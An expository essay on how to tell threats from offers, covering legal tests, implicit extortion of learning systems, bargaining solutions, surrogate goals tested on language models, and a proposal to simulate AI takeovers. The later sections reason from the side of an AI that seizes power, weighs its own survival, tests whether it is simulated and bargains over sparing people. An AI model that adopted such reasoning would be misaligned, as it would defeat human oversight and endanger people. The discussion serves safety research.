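Courts have to work this out when someone tries to escape an agreement made under pressure. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) tries to explain why American law sometimes condemns and sometimes allows threats to do something lawful. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred if no threat had been possible. If the act would have occurred anyway, he calls the message an uncontrived warning.

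In a New Jersey case from 1959, a couple agreed to buy a house in a new development, then decided to divorce. They told the seller that unless he cancelled the sale and returned their deposit, they would buy the house and resell it to someone undesirable, which would lower the value of his neighbouring land. Elhauge argues that the threat was contrived, because the couple would probably have lowered their own resale price by selling only to undesirable buyers. If such a buyer had instead offered 10% above the market price, they would have sold to that buyer anyway, and the seller would have wanted to know in time to make a deal.

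The test also allows for uncertainty. If an undesirable buyer had an even chance of winning the bidding, the couple could truthfully warn the seller of those odds. Telling him the buyer was certain to win would be a contrived threat, because it would overstate the likelihood of the harm.

The no-threat test handles the counterexamples to the cost condition. Alice would not have made her $600 deposit if she couldn't threaten anyone, and Elhauge says that a threat remains contrived when the threatener made it credible through steps of this kind. In the case where Alice presses the button to frighten nineteen other people, she also would not have pressed it if she couldn't threaten anyone.

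Elhauge reduces the test to a ranking of three outcomes for the threatener. *C* is what she gets if things stay as they are, *M* is what she gets if the target gives in, and *T* is what she gets if she does what she threatened. She always likes *M* best. The threat is contrived if *C* is greater than *T*, and a warning if *T* is greater. For Alice and her button, *C* is $10,000 and *T* is $9,500. For the bank, *C* is $0 and *T* is $130,000.

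From this ranking he argues that the law should prevent contrived threats and permit warnings. If a warning is banned, the harmful act happens, even though both sides would have preferred a deal. Banning a contrived threat never prevents a deal that would have increased the two sides' combined wealth. If a change to a contract is worth $3,000 to a supplier and costs her customer $2,000, she can pay the customer $2,500 to accept it. Alice has no such option, because she would gain exactly what Bob pays.

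This is useful to Bob as well as to judges. A court that won't enforce the agreement takes away the threatener's gain, much as a known policy of refusal does. If Bob refuses only contrived threats, he can still benefit from responding to warnings, such as the bank's letter.

Judges can infer from the circumstances what would have happened otherwise. In another case Elhauge discusses, a company supplying gear parts for Navy radar sets threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer paid higher prices, even for parts already delivered, and gave it all the parts orders on a second contract. The supplier blamed rising costs, but a firm losing money on its parts is unlikely to insist on supplying more of them, and future costs can't justify charging more for past deliveries.

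The test becomes unclear when the threatened act is simply a refusal to trade, because the result depends on what Alice could still do if she could not threaten Bob. If she could not name a price for her lamp, there would be no sale, and her price is an offer. If she could haggle but not issue an ultimatum, she would probably settle for less than $1,220, so the ultimatum is a threat.

One also has to decide who to imagine being unable to make threats. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back to the couple. In one version he was photographing somebody else, and in another he waits in places where such couples meet. In a third, he works in those places but didn't choose them for the money, and photographers who work elsewhere leave the trade because they can't make a living. In that case, he would still have taken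 the picture if he alone had been unable to demand money, but he might not have lasted in the job if no photographer had been able to.

Under Elhauge's test, the photographer's demand is a contrived threat if he would otherwise delete the picture, however innocently he took it, but a warning if he would otherwise sell it to a newspaper.

### Extortion without a demand

Without telling Omar what she wanted, Nina could stop cleaning and start again whenever he did his share. He would eventually learn to help. Paul Christiano's *Implicit extortion* (2018) is about this kind of pressure. In its simplest example, a manipulator asks for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack whenever the target fails to pay. A person would recognise this as extortion, but a reinforcement learning system, which tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards, might learn only that paying works better.

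The manipulator doesn't need a very efficient way of doing harm. Suppose the system pays nine times out of ten and refuses once to see what happens. The manipulator spends $500 on an attack that costs the system $150. It has collected $900, so it makes a profit of $400, and the system learns that losing $100 is better than losing $150. In general, the scheme is profitable if

(gain from payment / cost of paying) × (harm to target / cost of harming) > ε

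where ε is the share of occasions on which the system experiments with refusing. Here the left side is 1 × 0.3 and ε is 0.1.

Teaching the system to pay could be expensive, because it would refuse often at first and the manipulator would have to punish each refusal. Christiano suggests starting with rewards. The manipulator could return $20 for every $10 it receives, then gradually cut the reward and introduce punishments once the system has formed the habit of paying. The system may never detect that a generous offer has turned into extortion.

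The no-threat test covers such cases only if "threat" includes any plan to make harm depend on what the target does, announced or not. Even then, the target has to suspect the plan. If a manipulator secretly runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, the company may conclude that its customers dislike change. Christiano points out that even UDT won't protect a target that doesn't know another agent is behind the pattern. He doesn't think any simple rule from decision theory would solve the problem.

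He also gives an example in which humans apply the pressure. When bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with a second, which in effect punishes bacteria for developing resistance. No single bacterium can respond to an incentive, but the population does, because the treatment changes which bacteria survive. This makes it even harder to say what an unresponsive target would be.

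### Being known to refuse

Christiano writes that a target would prefer not to be the kind of agent that is vulnerable to extortion. In the discussion under his essay, this becomes a definition. A demand is extortion if you are worse off when others expect you to pay, and trade if you are better off. The reader of Armstrong's post who suggested changing Alice's beliefs drew the same distinction, and added that a target should care less about defaults than about how its own behaviour, or others' beliefs about it, would affect what happens.

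This is the known-refuser test, and it comes closest to what Bob wants to know. By this test, he should heed the bank, because nobody lends to a man known to ignore repossession letters. He should also refuse Alice's price for the lamp, because he would gain $400 instead of $80 if he were known never to pay more than $900.

But the same argument also applies to a price of $900. If Alice knew that Bob never paid more than $501, she would do better to sell at that price than to keep the lamp, and he would gain $799. Even an equal split of the gains would then count as extortion, as would any other price that leaves her more than a dollar of profit.

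A second buyer would change this. If somebody else will pay Alice $900, Bob would lose the lamp if he never paid more than $501, so asking him for $900 is an ordinary offer. Under the known-refuser test, whether Alice is trading with Bob or extorting him can therefore depend on who else wants the lamp, even if she treats him the same way.

The test also counts some self-defence as a threat. A woman who would scream and scratch if anyone grabbed her purse deters thieves. A thief would be better off if she knew he could not be deterred and let go of the purse at once, so her readiness to fight is a threat against him under this test.

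Extortion and trade may differ only in degree. Nineteenth-century railway companies reportedly put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that more people would buy second-class tickets. The third-class journey was still worth the fare, but the company would have had no reason to make it uncomfortable if it couldn't sell passengers a more comfortable one. Software companies do something similar when they make it hard to switch to a rival's product. Even if we call these cases mostly trade with some extortion mixed in, Bob has to accept or refuse each deal as a whole, so a policy of refusing threats still needs a cut-off for how much extortion a deal can contain.

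### A test that confirms its own answer

The known-refuser test refers to "demands like hers". If that means threats, Bob must already know which demands are threats to use the test. If it means only Alice's demand, the answer depends on how she would react to his refusal, and she may be using the same test on him.

Suppose she insists on $1,220 for the lamp and Bob insists on paying no more than $900. Each refuses threats but gives way to ordinary bargaining. The test would confirm either of two ways they could label each other's demands.

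| Bob thinks Alice's price is | Alice thinks Bob's limit is | Sale price | Alice gains | Bob gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | Ordinary bargaining | $900 | $400 | $400 |
| Ordinary bargaining | A threat | $1,220 | $720 | $80 |

When the lamp sells for $900, Alice gives in, so Bob benefits from being known to refuse, and her price was indeed a threat. She was also right not to treat his limit as a threat, because he would have kept to it and she would have sold nothing. When the lamp sells for $1,220, the same reasoning applies with their roles reversed, so the test confirms whichever pair of labels they started with.

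If both see a threat, there is no sale. Both were then wrong by the test, since neither gained anything by refusing.

Even the button can stop counting as a threat. If Alice regards Bob's refusals as threats and never yields to threats, she will press it whatever his policy is. Bob then gains nothing from being known to refuse her, so by this test she isn't threatening him. Armstrong noticed a related symmetry in Nesov's suggestion that an agent faces blackmail if it should accept a loss in its actual situation to make that situation less likely to arise. He objected that this also describes the blackmailer, who commits to a ruinous act to make refusal less likely.

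Elhauge finds a similar circularity in proposals to judge threats by their credibility. Whether a threatener would follow through can depend on her reputation, whose value can depend on whether courts enforce the agreements she obtains. A court can't use credibility to decide what to enforce if its decision determines what is credible. Bob has the same problem, because he can use the known-refuser test to check his policy against Alice's once both are fixed, but he needed the test to choose his policy.

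### When the plan depends on the prediction

A and B can avoid disagreeing over how many paperclips are normal by asking instead how many A would have made if B did not exist. If both know enough about A, they should get the same answer.

Defining a threat becomes harder if A acted earlier with B in mind. Suppose A has made 100 paperclips only because it expects civilisations like B to exist, and will melt them unless B helps the animals. If B didn't exist, A would melt nothing, so the plan is a threat under the missing-target test, which looks at the harmful act. But without B there would have been no paperclips either, so if B refuses, it ends up with exactly what it would have had anyway. Under a test that compares outcomes, the plan is therefore an offer.

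A threatener may exist only because of a prediction about its target. Suppose a third civilisation will create A, which sincerely likes melting paperclips, only if it predicts that B would give in. If B's policy is to refuse and the prediction is accurate, the civilisation won't create A. B therefore can't find out whether A would melt a known refuser's paperclips by looking at worlds where B refuses, because A doesn't exist in those worlds.

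The known-refuser test has a deeper problem if B decides by running a fixed procedure. B's answer to A's plan is then already settled, just as the sum of 6288 and 1048 is. Applying the test means working out what A would have done if the procedure had returned a different answer. This is a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts a fact of logic or mathematics. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition that B refuses would imply both that A leaves the paperclips alone and that A melts them.

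People reason about such suppositions without much trouble. An engineer can ask what would have happened to a bridge if a calculation had given a different answer, without drawing absurd conclusions. But decision theorists have no accepted account of which other facts should change along with the answer and which should stay the same.

Whether B faces a threat depends on the missing account. According to LDT, a policy of refusal would have stopped A if A runs an exact copy of B's procedure, but not if A only looks at how civilisations on similar planets usually behave. The case between these is harder, where A runs a simplified copy that leaves out most of B's reasoning but nearly always gives the same answer. Nobody has a rule for how much of B's reasoning the copy must share for its answer to change if B's did.

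If B decides that the simplified copy is too different from itself to count, it will see no point in refusing and will give in. If the copy is accurate, it will give in too, and A will go ahead with the plan.

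## Rules meant to work without a definition of threats

Every definition so far leaves Bob unsure about some demands. He might do better with a rule he can apply to every demand without first deciding whether it is a threat. The simplest such rule changes only how often he gives in.

### Giving in some of the time

Threatening Bob is worthwhile for Alice only if the chance that he pays is more than one third. Suppose he pays at random 33% of the time. Alice then loses $5 on average by threatening him, so if she can predict this, she leaves him alone, just as she would if he always refused. If she threatens him by mistake, he loses $7,030 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. Always refusing is better than always paying only if Alice threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as payers. Paying 33% of the time is better than always paying if she threatens people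 who do so less than a seventh as often as payers.

Yudkowsky explained the idea in a long work of online fiction, where children learn it by dividing sweets. It also works in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the second player thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4, she accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer would keep $6, so he expects slightly less than the $5 he would have got from an even split. For the same reason, she accepts an offer of $1 with probability just under 5/9. Rejecting every offer below $5 would discourage low offers just as well, but she would get nothing when somebody made one anyway.

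She could also accept each offer with a probability equal to her share, such as 40% for an offer of $4. An even split is still the proposer's best offer, but she loses many more deals.

The more a threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, the more often the target can give in without making the threat worthwhile. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, Bob could pay 83% of the time, but if it cost her nothing, he would have to refuse every time. In a game of Chicken where a crash is worth -100 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and the fair result is worth 2, a driver can swerve 97% of the time against a bully and still leave the bully worse off than a fair opponent.

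The rule also works well when people disagree slightly about what is fair. Suppose Bob thinks $900 is a fair price for Alice's lamp, which is worth $500 to her, and she asks for $1,000. She would gain $500 instead of $400, so he buys with a probability just under four fifths. About one in five such sales fail, and he never has to decide whether her price is a threat.

However, Bob needs to know Alice's payoffs. If he thinks pressing costs her $500 when it really costs $100, paying 33% of the time gives her an average profit of $263. To keep her from profiting, he would have to pay no more than 9% of the time. Samin's fallback is to refuse any threat from someone whose payoffs are unknown, but this works only if Bob can already recognise a threat.

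Bob also needs a fair outcome to compare Alice's demand with. The one-third figure assumes that the fair outcome is for Alice to keep quiet and for each to keep $10,000. If their dispute is an ordinary game of Chicken whose fair outcome is a $500 payment to Alice, she is entitled to $10,500, and Bob can pay the full $1,000 almost two thirds of the time. To choose between these figures, he must decide whether owning a button entitles her to anything, which is the question in the old dispute about baselines.

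The bank's repossession letter raises the same problem. If it is fair for the bank to get its $150,000 back, Bob should pay with certainty. If it were fair for Bob to live in the house for free, no probability of paying would work, because the bank can get $130,000 by selling the house whatever he does.

It is also unclear whether Bob should change his idea of fairness when other people keep rejecting it. If he does, Alice can shift it by being stubborn, but if he doesn't, they may keep losing deals indefinitely. In complicated negotiations, their ideas of fairness could be so far apart that the rule wastes nearly as much as never giving in.

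### Bargaining from a disagreement point

Bargaining theorists have proposed fair outcomes that two sides could agree in advance to use. John Nash's solution of 1950 maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (*u*₁ − *t*₁)(*u*₂ − *t*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what they get from an agreement and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are what they get at the disagreement point. When they can pay each other, the solution makes the total as large as possible and splits the gain over the disagreement point equally. If the lamp is worth $1,300 to Bob and the disagreement point is no sale, the price is $900.

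*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to situations with threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and then both apply his earlier bargaining solution. Harsanyi and Selten, quoted in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), call threats "fixed" if the situation determines what happens without an agreement, and "variable" if the parties choose it.

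Suppose Alice brings her button to the lamp sale and commits to pressing it if they fail to agree, which would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. Selling the lamp creates $800 of gains, so an agreement is worth $11,300 more than a breakdown, and each side should get half of that. The price of the lamp rises from $900 to $5,650. Bob ends up $4,350 worse off than if he had never met Alice, but compared with a breakdown, he gains as much as she does.

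*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) points out that Nash's solution and its main rivals give the same answer when players can make side payments. The paper calculates this answer, now known as the CoCo value, by splitting a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In its example, two hot-dog sellers, here called Vera and Walt, each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vera makes $3 per customer and Walt makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

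| Where they sell | Vera earns | Walt earns | Half the total | Half of Vera's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the airport | $120 | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| Vera at the airport, Walt at the beach | $240 | $200 | $220 | $20 |
| Vera at the beach, Walt at the airport | $600 | $80 | $340 | $260 |
| Both at the beach | $300 | $100 | $200 | $100 |

In the cooperative part, both want half their total earnings to be as large as possible, which gives $340. In the competitive part, Vera tries to increase her lead and Walt tries to reduce it. She goes to the beach, he follows her, and half her lead is $100. Her CoCo value is $340 + $100 = $440, and his is $340 − $100 = $240. To reach these figures, Vera sells alone at the beach, earns $600, and pays Walt $160 to stay at the airport. If they had competed, both would have gone to the beach, and Vera would have made $300 and Walt $100.

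This seems reasonable for hot dogs, but the same calculation makes Bob pay Alice $4,750 in the button case, almost five times what she asked for. It adds half the total if she leaves the button alone, which is $10,000, to half her lead if she presses it, which is $4,750. The CoCo value doesn't need a definition of a threat only because it rewards all threats.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that players who expect to use this rule have a reason to invent worse and worse ways to hurt each other, though not to use them. If Alice finds a way to do Bob $1,000 of harm at no cost to herself, she can charge him $500 not to use it.

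Kalai and Kalai derive the value from five axioms. Diffractor rejects the one implying that a player can never be worse off for gaining an option. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can expect everyone else to swerve. If she installs one, the others will start asking her to swerve some of the time, so the new option makes her worse off.

Diffractor's first repair requires each side's fallback to be its best response to the other's. If the talks fail, Alice does better by not pressing the button, so the disagreement point is $10,000 each and Bob pays nothing. This brings back the cost condition, which counts a harmful plan as a threat only if carrying it out would cost the threatener something. Like that condition, the repair doesn't protect Bob if Alice enjoys ruining people so much that pressing leaves her $100 better off. Pressing then becomes her fallback,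 and Bob has to pay her $5,050.

One commenter pointed out that the sides would then have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. Many games also have several suitable pairs of fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, makes the payment depend on what the threatener would gain. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Imagine that a coin toss decides who moves first. If Alice does, she picks an action and assumes that Bob would otherwise respond in whatever way is best for him. She then pays him just enough to respond in the way that is best for the two of them together. Let *S*(Alice) be the most she can end up with by doing this. Bob now guarantees her that amount if she joins the best plan overall, and he keeps the rest. If Bob wins the toss, they swap roles. Alice's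 ROSE value is the average of the two cases:

ROSE(Alice) = ½*T* + ½[*S*(Alice) − *S*(Bob)]

where *T* is the largest total they can reach together.

In the button case, *T* is $20,000. If Alice moves first, she gets $10,000 by leaving the button alone and $9,500 by pressing it, so *S*(Alice) is $10,000. If Bob moves first, he must leave her the $10,000 she could get anyway, so *S*(Bob) is also $10,000. The two values are equal, so they cancel out and Bob pays nothing. If Alice enjoyed ruining people enough that pressing the button was worth $10,100 to her, Bob would pay her $100.

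| Case | CoCo value | Best-response fallbacks | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | Bob pays $4,750 | Bob pays nothing | Bob pays nothing |
| Alice would enjoy ruining Bob | Bob pays $5,050 | Bob pays $5,050 | Bob pays $100 |
| Hot-dog sellers | Vera pays $160 | Vera pays $160 | Vera pays $40 |
| Baker with a loaf worth $3 to a customer | She pays $1.50 | She pays up to $1.50 | She pays almost nothing |

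Diffractor proves that no player's ROSE value changes when every player gets buttons that destroy the other players' payoffs, however powerful the buttons are. Players can press these buttons alongside any other action, without lowering their own payoff. If Alice presses one against Bob, the total payoff and the amount Bob could get for himself fall equally, so the button doesn't increase what she can extract from him.

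The proof covers only harm that Bob suffers equally whatever he does. Suppose he runs a market stall that earns him $1,000, and Alice would gain $400 if he closed it. Without a threat, her ROSE value is zero. If she can set a device that does $10,000 of damage only if he opens the stall, he pays her $200 under the rule. A more destructive device wouldn't raise the payment, because the payment depends on her $400 gain. Diffractor admits that such threats are still profitable, though less so than under the CoCo value, and has since mentioned an unfinished alternative that avoids the problem. Part of the difficulty is that a conditional threat can look much like a conditional reward.

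The last row of the table comes from a reader's objection. A baker has already made a loaf and can give it to a customer or throw it away. He has no use for it, so under the ROSE value the customer pays him about a cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit. If he phoned the customer before buying $1 of ingredients, she would agree to pay $1.01, or $2.02 if there were only an even chance that she would want the bread. He would cover his costs and earn practically nothing.

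The rule treats the baker this way because binning the loaf gains him nothing and costs the customer $3, which is the same payoff structure as pressing a destructive button. The payoffs don't show who owns what, so the rule can't draw the distinction most people would, that the baker may throw away his own loaf but Alice may not destroy Bob's savings.

The ROSE price also depends on how the game is set up. If Alice can hand over her lamp or keep it, and Bob's only action is to pay, the price is $500, so she makes no profit. If nothing can happen until both agree on a contract, the price is $900. Someone has to decide which description fits the sale, and that choice in effect determines whether Alice may charge for not withholding the lamp.

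Even a perfect solution would protect only agents that shared it. In Kokotajlo's story about commitment races, two AIs commit to different bargaining solutions and end up at war.

### Giving the threatener a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to draw threats towards a loss that the agent's owner doesn't mind, so that the threats are harmless if someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he compares a surrogate goal to a honeypot.

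Suppose an AI agent makes Bob's decisions. When Alice threatens to press the button, the agent pays her 60% of the time, and she always presses it if the agent refuses. Each threat costs Bob $4,600 on average and earns her $400. Now suppose the agent learns to mind Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as it minds her ruining Bob, and she threatens to burn the money instead. The agent still pays 60% of the time, so she still earns $400 on average. When it refuses, she burns her $500 and Bob keeps his savings, so his average loss falls to $600.

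This is a safe Pareto improvement, the kind of change that the Center on Long-Term Risk studies in its April 2026 agenda. Alice and Bob don't have to agree on a fair split first, and nobody has to judge whether her original threat was justified.

In this example, though, Alice earns the same from either threat, so she has no reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could also become a little less willing to give in to threats against the real goal. But a threatener who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn agent and might do more real harm. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

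Bob may also be tempted to cheat by having his agent refuse more often once refusing no longer hurts him, but then Alice would go back to threatening to press the button. So the agent has to take the burning of her money seriously even though Bob doesn't. The agenda's tentative advice is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already minds the harmless loss has an incentive to avoid threats when it decides how much to demand, so it has less reason to ask for more.

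The agenda describes another kind of safe Pareto improvement, which requires a concept of failed negotiation but not of a threat. Each agent bargains as it otherwise would, but if their demands turn out to be incompatible, each proposes a less destructive outcome. If the two proposals match, that outcome replaces the original one. In the agenda's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor, and one demands 50% while the other demands 80%. Originally, one of them would then have set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to seize power, but neither uses the device.

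However, softening a clash can make threats less risky for the person making them. The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which, under certain conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. Under such an arrangement, a clash would leave Alice with at least $10,000 and Bob with at least $9,000. She could then threaten a known refuser at no risk, and Bob could end up as poor as if he had paid. His refusal protected him only because a clash would have cost her $500. A surrogate goal keeps that cost, since she still has to burn the money.

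The agenda compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the others to demand more. To check this, Bob would have to know what Alice would have demanded without the arrangement, the same kind of question that made the counterfactual tests for threats hard to apply.

### Surrogate goals in language models

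Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

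The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, and sampled 20 answers per scenario. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. A model that never gives in already treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike, so the researchers added instructions saying that giving in can be rational, with examples of threats to accept and threats to ignore. Models also tended to give in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to them as readily as to ordinary threats.

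The researchers suspect that in the models' training data, someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They also instructed the models not to assume this, so the "default" behaviour in the experiment depends partly on their prompts.

They tried four ways of making a model respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. The simplest was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers. The other two used the three separate prompts for detecting, translating and answering a threat, and in one of them a fine-tuned model did the translating.

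| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% if the model reasons in writing first, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for some other reason. A few were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatened" a house full of cash. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent with the surrogate goal would start protecting banknotes everywhere, perhaps by campaigning against artists who burn them.

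Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, training it on 69 of the scenarios and testing it on the other 32. It learned better from its own earlier answers than from GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 also did poorly with the three-step method, because it refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. Newer models might do better, but they might also be more likely to notice that a surrogate threat is harmless and refuse to give in to it.

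The three-step method begins by asking a model whether the text contains a coercive threat. An agent that really cared about unburnt money in every situation wouldn't need this step, but it would waste Bob's resources on the artists. To avoid that, the agent has to distinguish threats from everything else, which surrogate goals seemed to make unnecessary.

The detection prompt describes a coercive threat as one agent intimidating another to gain something and excludes natural hazards, but the model must judge what counts as intimidation. The researchers evaluated the whole procedure and did not score this step separately. The small changes in the 1,216 other scenarios suggest that the model rarely flagged threats that weren't there, and the close match with ordinary threats suggests that it missed few.

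But these cases were easy to classify. People rarely have any other reason to burn their own money, so someone who says she will do so unless she gets what she wants is almost certainly making a threat. Ordinary demands are harder. The researchers' examples of threats worth giving in to include an employee who will join a competitor unless she gets a raise, and a rival who will open a shop nearby unless he gets a discount. If the employee already has a better job offer, or the new shop would make money anyway, the demand would be a warning under the cost condition.

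Hard cases are rarer if the surrogate is something people seldom have another reason to destroy, but some would remain. Suppose an artist who burns banknotes as a protest tells Bob's agent that she will stop for $1,000. She would burn them anyway, so she isn't threatening anyone, and Bob doesn't care what she does with her money. But if the model misclassifies her proposal as a threat, it will translate the proposal into a threat to harm Bob, and the agent may pay her.

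## Sorting human pledges into offers and threats

An AI with a policy of refusing threats could misread a human promise, just as Bob's agent could misread the artist's proposal. The most detailed promise of this kind comes from *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and small changes to its terms can turn it from an offer into a threat.

### Ten planets or a server

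Matolcsi's plan begins in a future where humans have built a superintelligence that shares their aims and have settled a large part of the universe. It then has five steps:

1. The humans use a small share of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is only just capable of taking over its world. If computers can't manage this, the humans could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.
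2. An AI with other aims takes over a simulated world, and the humans watch what it does.
3. To earn a reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do all this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
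4. If the AI complies, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, on condition that it doesn't torture sentient beings there.
5. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the humans stop it. The best it can then expect is a server to run on.

Suppose an AI that has just taken over cares only about getting as many planets as possible, and puts the probability of being in a simulation at *p*. By sparing Earth, it gains ten planets if its world is simulated and loses one if its world is real. It should therefore spare Earth if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

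The AI can then conquer the rest of the universe. In doing so, it may become almost certain that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much. By then it has rewritten its code, so the discovery makes no difference to the people on Earth. The plan gets an AI of any kind to settle its policy before it learns which situation it is in, as an updateless agent does anyway.

The threshold for *p* depends on how many planets the AI receives. Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. If it killed half of humanity, it would get five planets, and sparing the rest would be worthwhile for the AI only if *p* was above 1/6. He would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left any humans alive and free, and the threshold would then be 1/3.

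The AI might also give up far more than one planet by sparing Earth. Turning the whole Earth into a factory could be the quickest way to start colonising space, and distant galaxies drift out of reach while the AI waits. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and he would promise it considerably more than it expected to lose. If the reward is always ten times the loss, the threshold stays at 1/11.

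How high *p* should be depends on how often civilisations succeed. If a fraction *q* of them build an AI that shares their aims, and each of those runs *n* simulations, then

*p* = *qn* / (*qn* + 1 − *q*)

If half of civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, *p* is 2/3. If only one in a hundred succeeds, each successful civilisation must run at least ten simulations to bring *p* above 1/11.

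Commenting on Matolcsi's essay, Soares objected that the number of simulations makes no difference if the AI cares about the world outside them. The formula supports his objection. Substituting it into the condition for sparing Earth produces 10*qn* > 1 − *q*, where 10*n* is the number of planets that each successful civilisation gives away. Giving a thousand simulated AIs ten planets each has the same effect as giving one of them 10,000. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises its expected number of planets. He would still run many simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons less strictly and is influenced by how likely it is to be in one.

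Soares at first called the plan a bad deal for the AI because he misread it as asking for the whole universe. When Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it asks for one planet, Soares agreed that this made the deal worthwhile. He still doubted that enough civilisations succeed to provide compensation on behalf of all those that fail.

Matolcsi's promise has also become weaker. Other readers warned him against binding himself to bargains that nobody yet understands, and he now says only that he will argue for the plan and help fund it if no serious new objection turns up. If the AI thinks that only half of the humans who simulate it would actually reward it, it should spare Earth only if *p* is above 1/6.

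### Paying in survival

An AI that only wants to survive, protect its reward signal, or finish some large but limited task has no use for planets offered in a deal. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask more of such an AI, because it gains so little from ruling a universe. They would ask it to build a successor that shares human aims and is designed to guarantee the original AI's protection, and to hand over power.

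| What the AI does in the simulation | Its chance of survival afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hands power to a successor that shares human aims | 100% |
| Keeps power but spares people | 50% |
| Harms people unnecessarily | At most 25% |

Sparing people is an easy choice for this AI because it gains at least 25 percentage points if it is in a simulation and loses almost nothing if it isn't. Handing over power is riskier, because in the real world the successor might fail to protect it. If the AI expects a 95% chance of surviving a real handover, it gains 50 points in a simulation and loses 5 in reality, so it should hand over power if *p* is above 1/11, the same threshold as before. Matolcsi later conceded that this part of the plan would probably fail, because other civilisations could simulate the same AI and ask it for something else.

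He chose the 25% deliberately, explaining in a footnote that he wants the AI to benefit from having been created whatever it does, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the bargain doesn't count as a threat. A one-in-four chance of living on is better than never having existed. But the humans in his plan would ordinarily let an uncooperative AI retire to a server, because they think they owe it that much. When the AI wants planets, they can let it retire and still have something to withhold. When it only wants to survive, survival is all they can withhold, so they switch off at least three out of four uncooperative AIs that they could have kept running.

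### Four pledges compared

The table below applies the tests from the last three sections to four pledges. The AI wants real planets, mildly prefers to stay in operation, and thinks *p* is above 1/11.

| Pledge | Purpose and cost | Baseline: nobody runs the simulation | Baseline: the AI keeps running | No threat possible | Known refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good treatment whatever it does | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
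| Ten planets for sparing people, otherwise a server | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Ten planets for sparing people, otherwise shutdown | Depends on what the humans would prefer | Offer | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Nothing for sparing people, otherwise punishment | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |

A pledge to treat an AI well whatever it does is neither a threat nor an offer, because the treatment doesn't depend on the AI's behavior. The pledge therefore gives the AI no direct incentive to spare anyone, though an AI that expects decent treatment has less to fear from leaving people in charge.

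Matolcsi's main proposal is an offer by every test. If the AI refuses, the humans keep ten planets that they would rather have anyway, and the AI is no worse off than if it had never run. Punishment is a threat by every test, because it would use up resources only to influence other AIs, and the humans would have no reason to bother if they knew that the AI would ignore it. Matolcsi also rejects punishment, arguing that nobody should set out to make another agent's goals fail.

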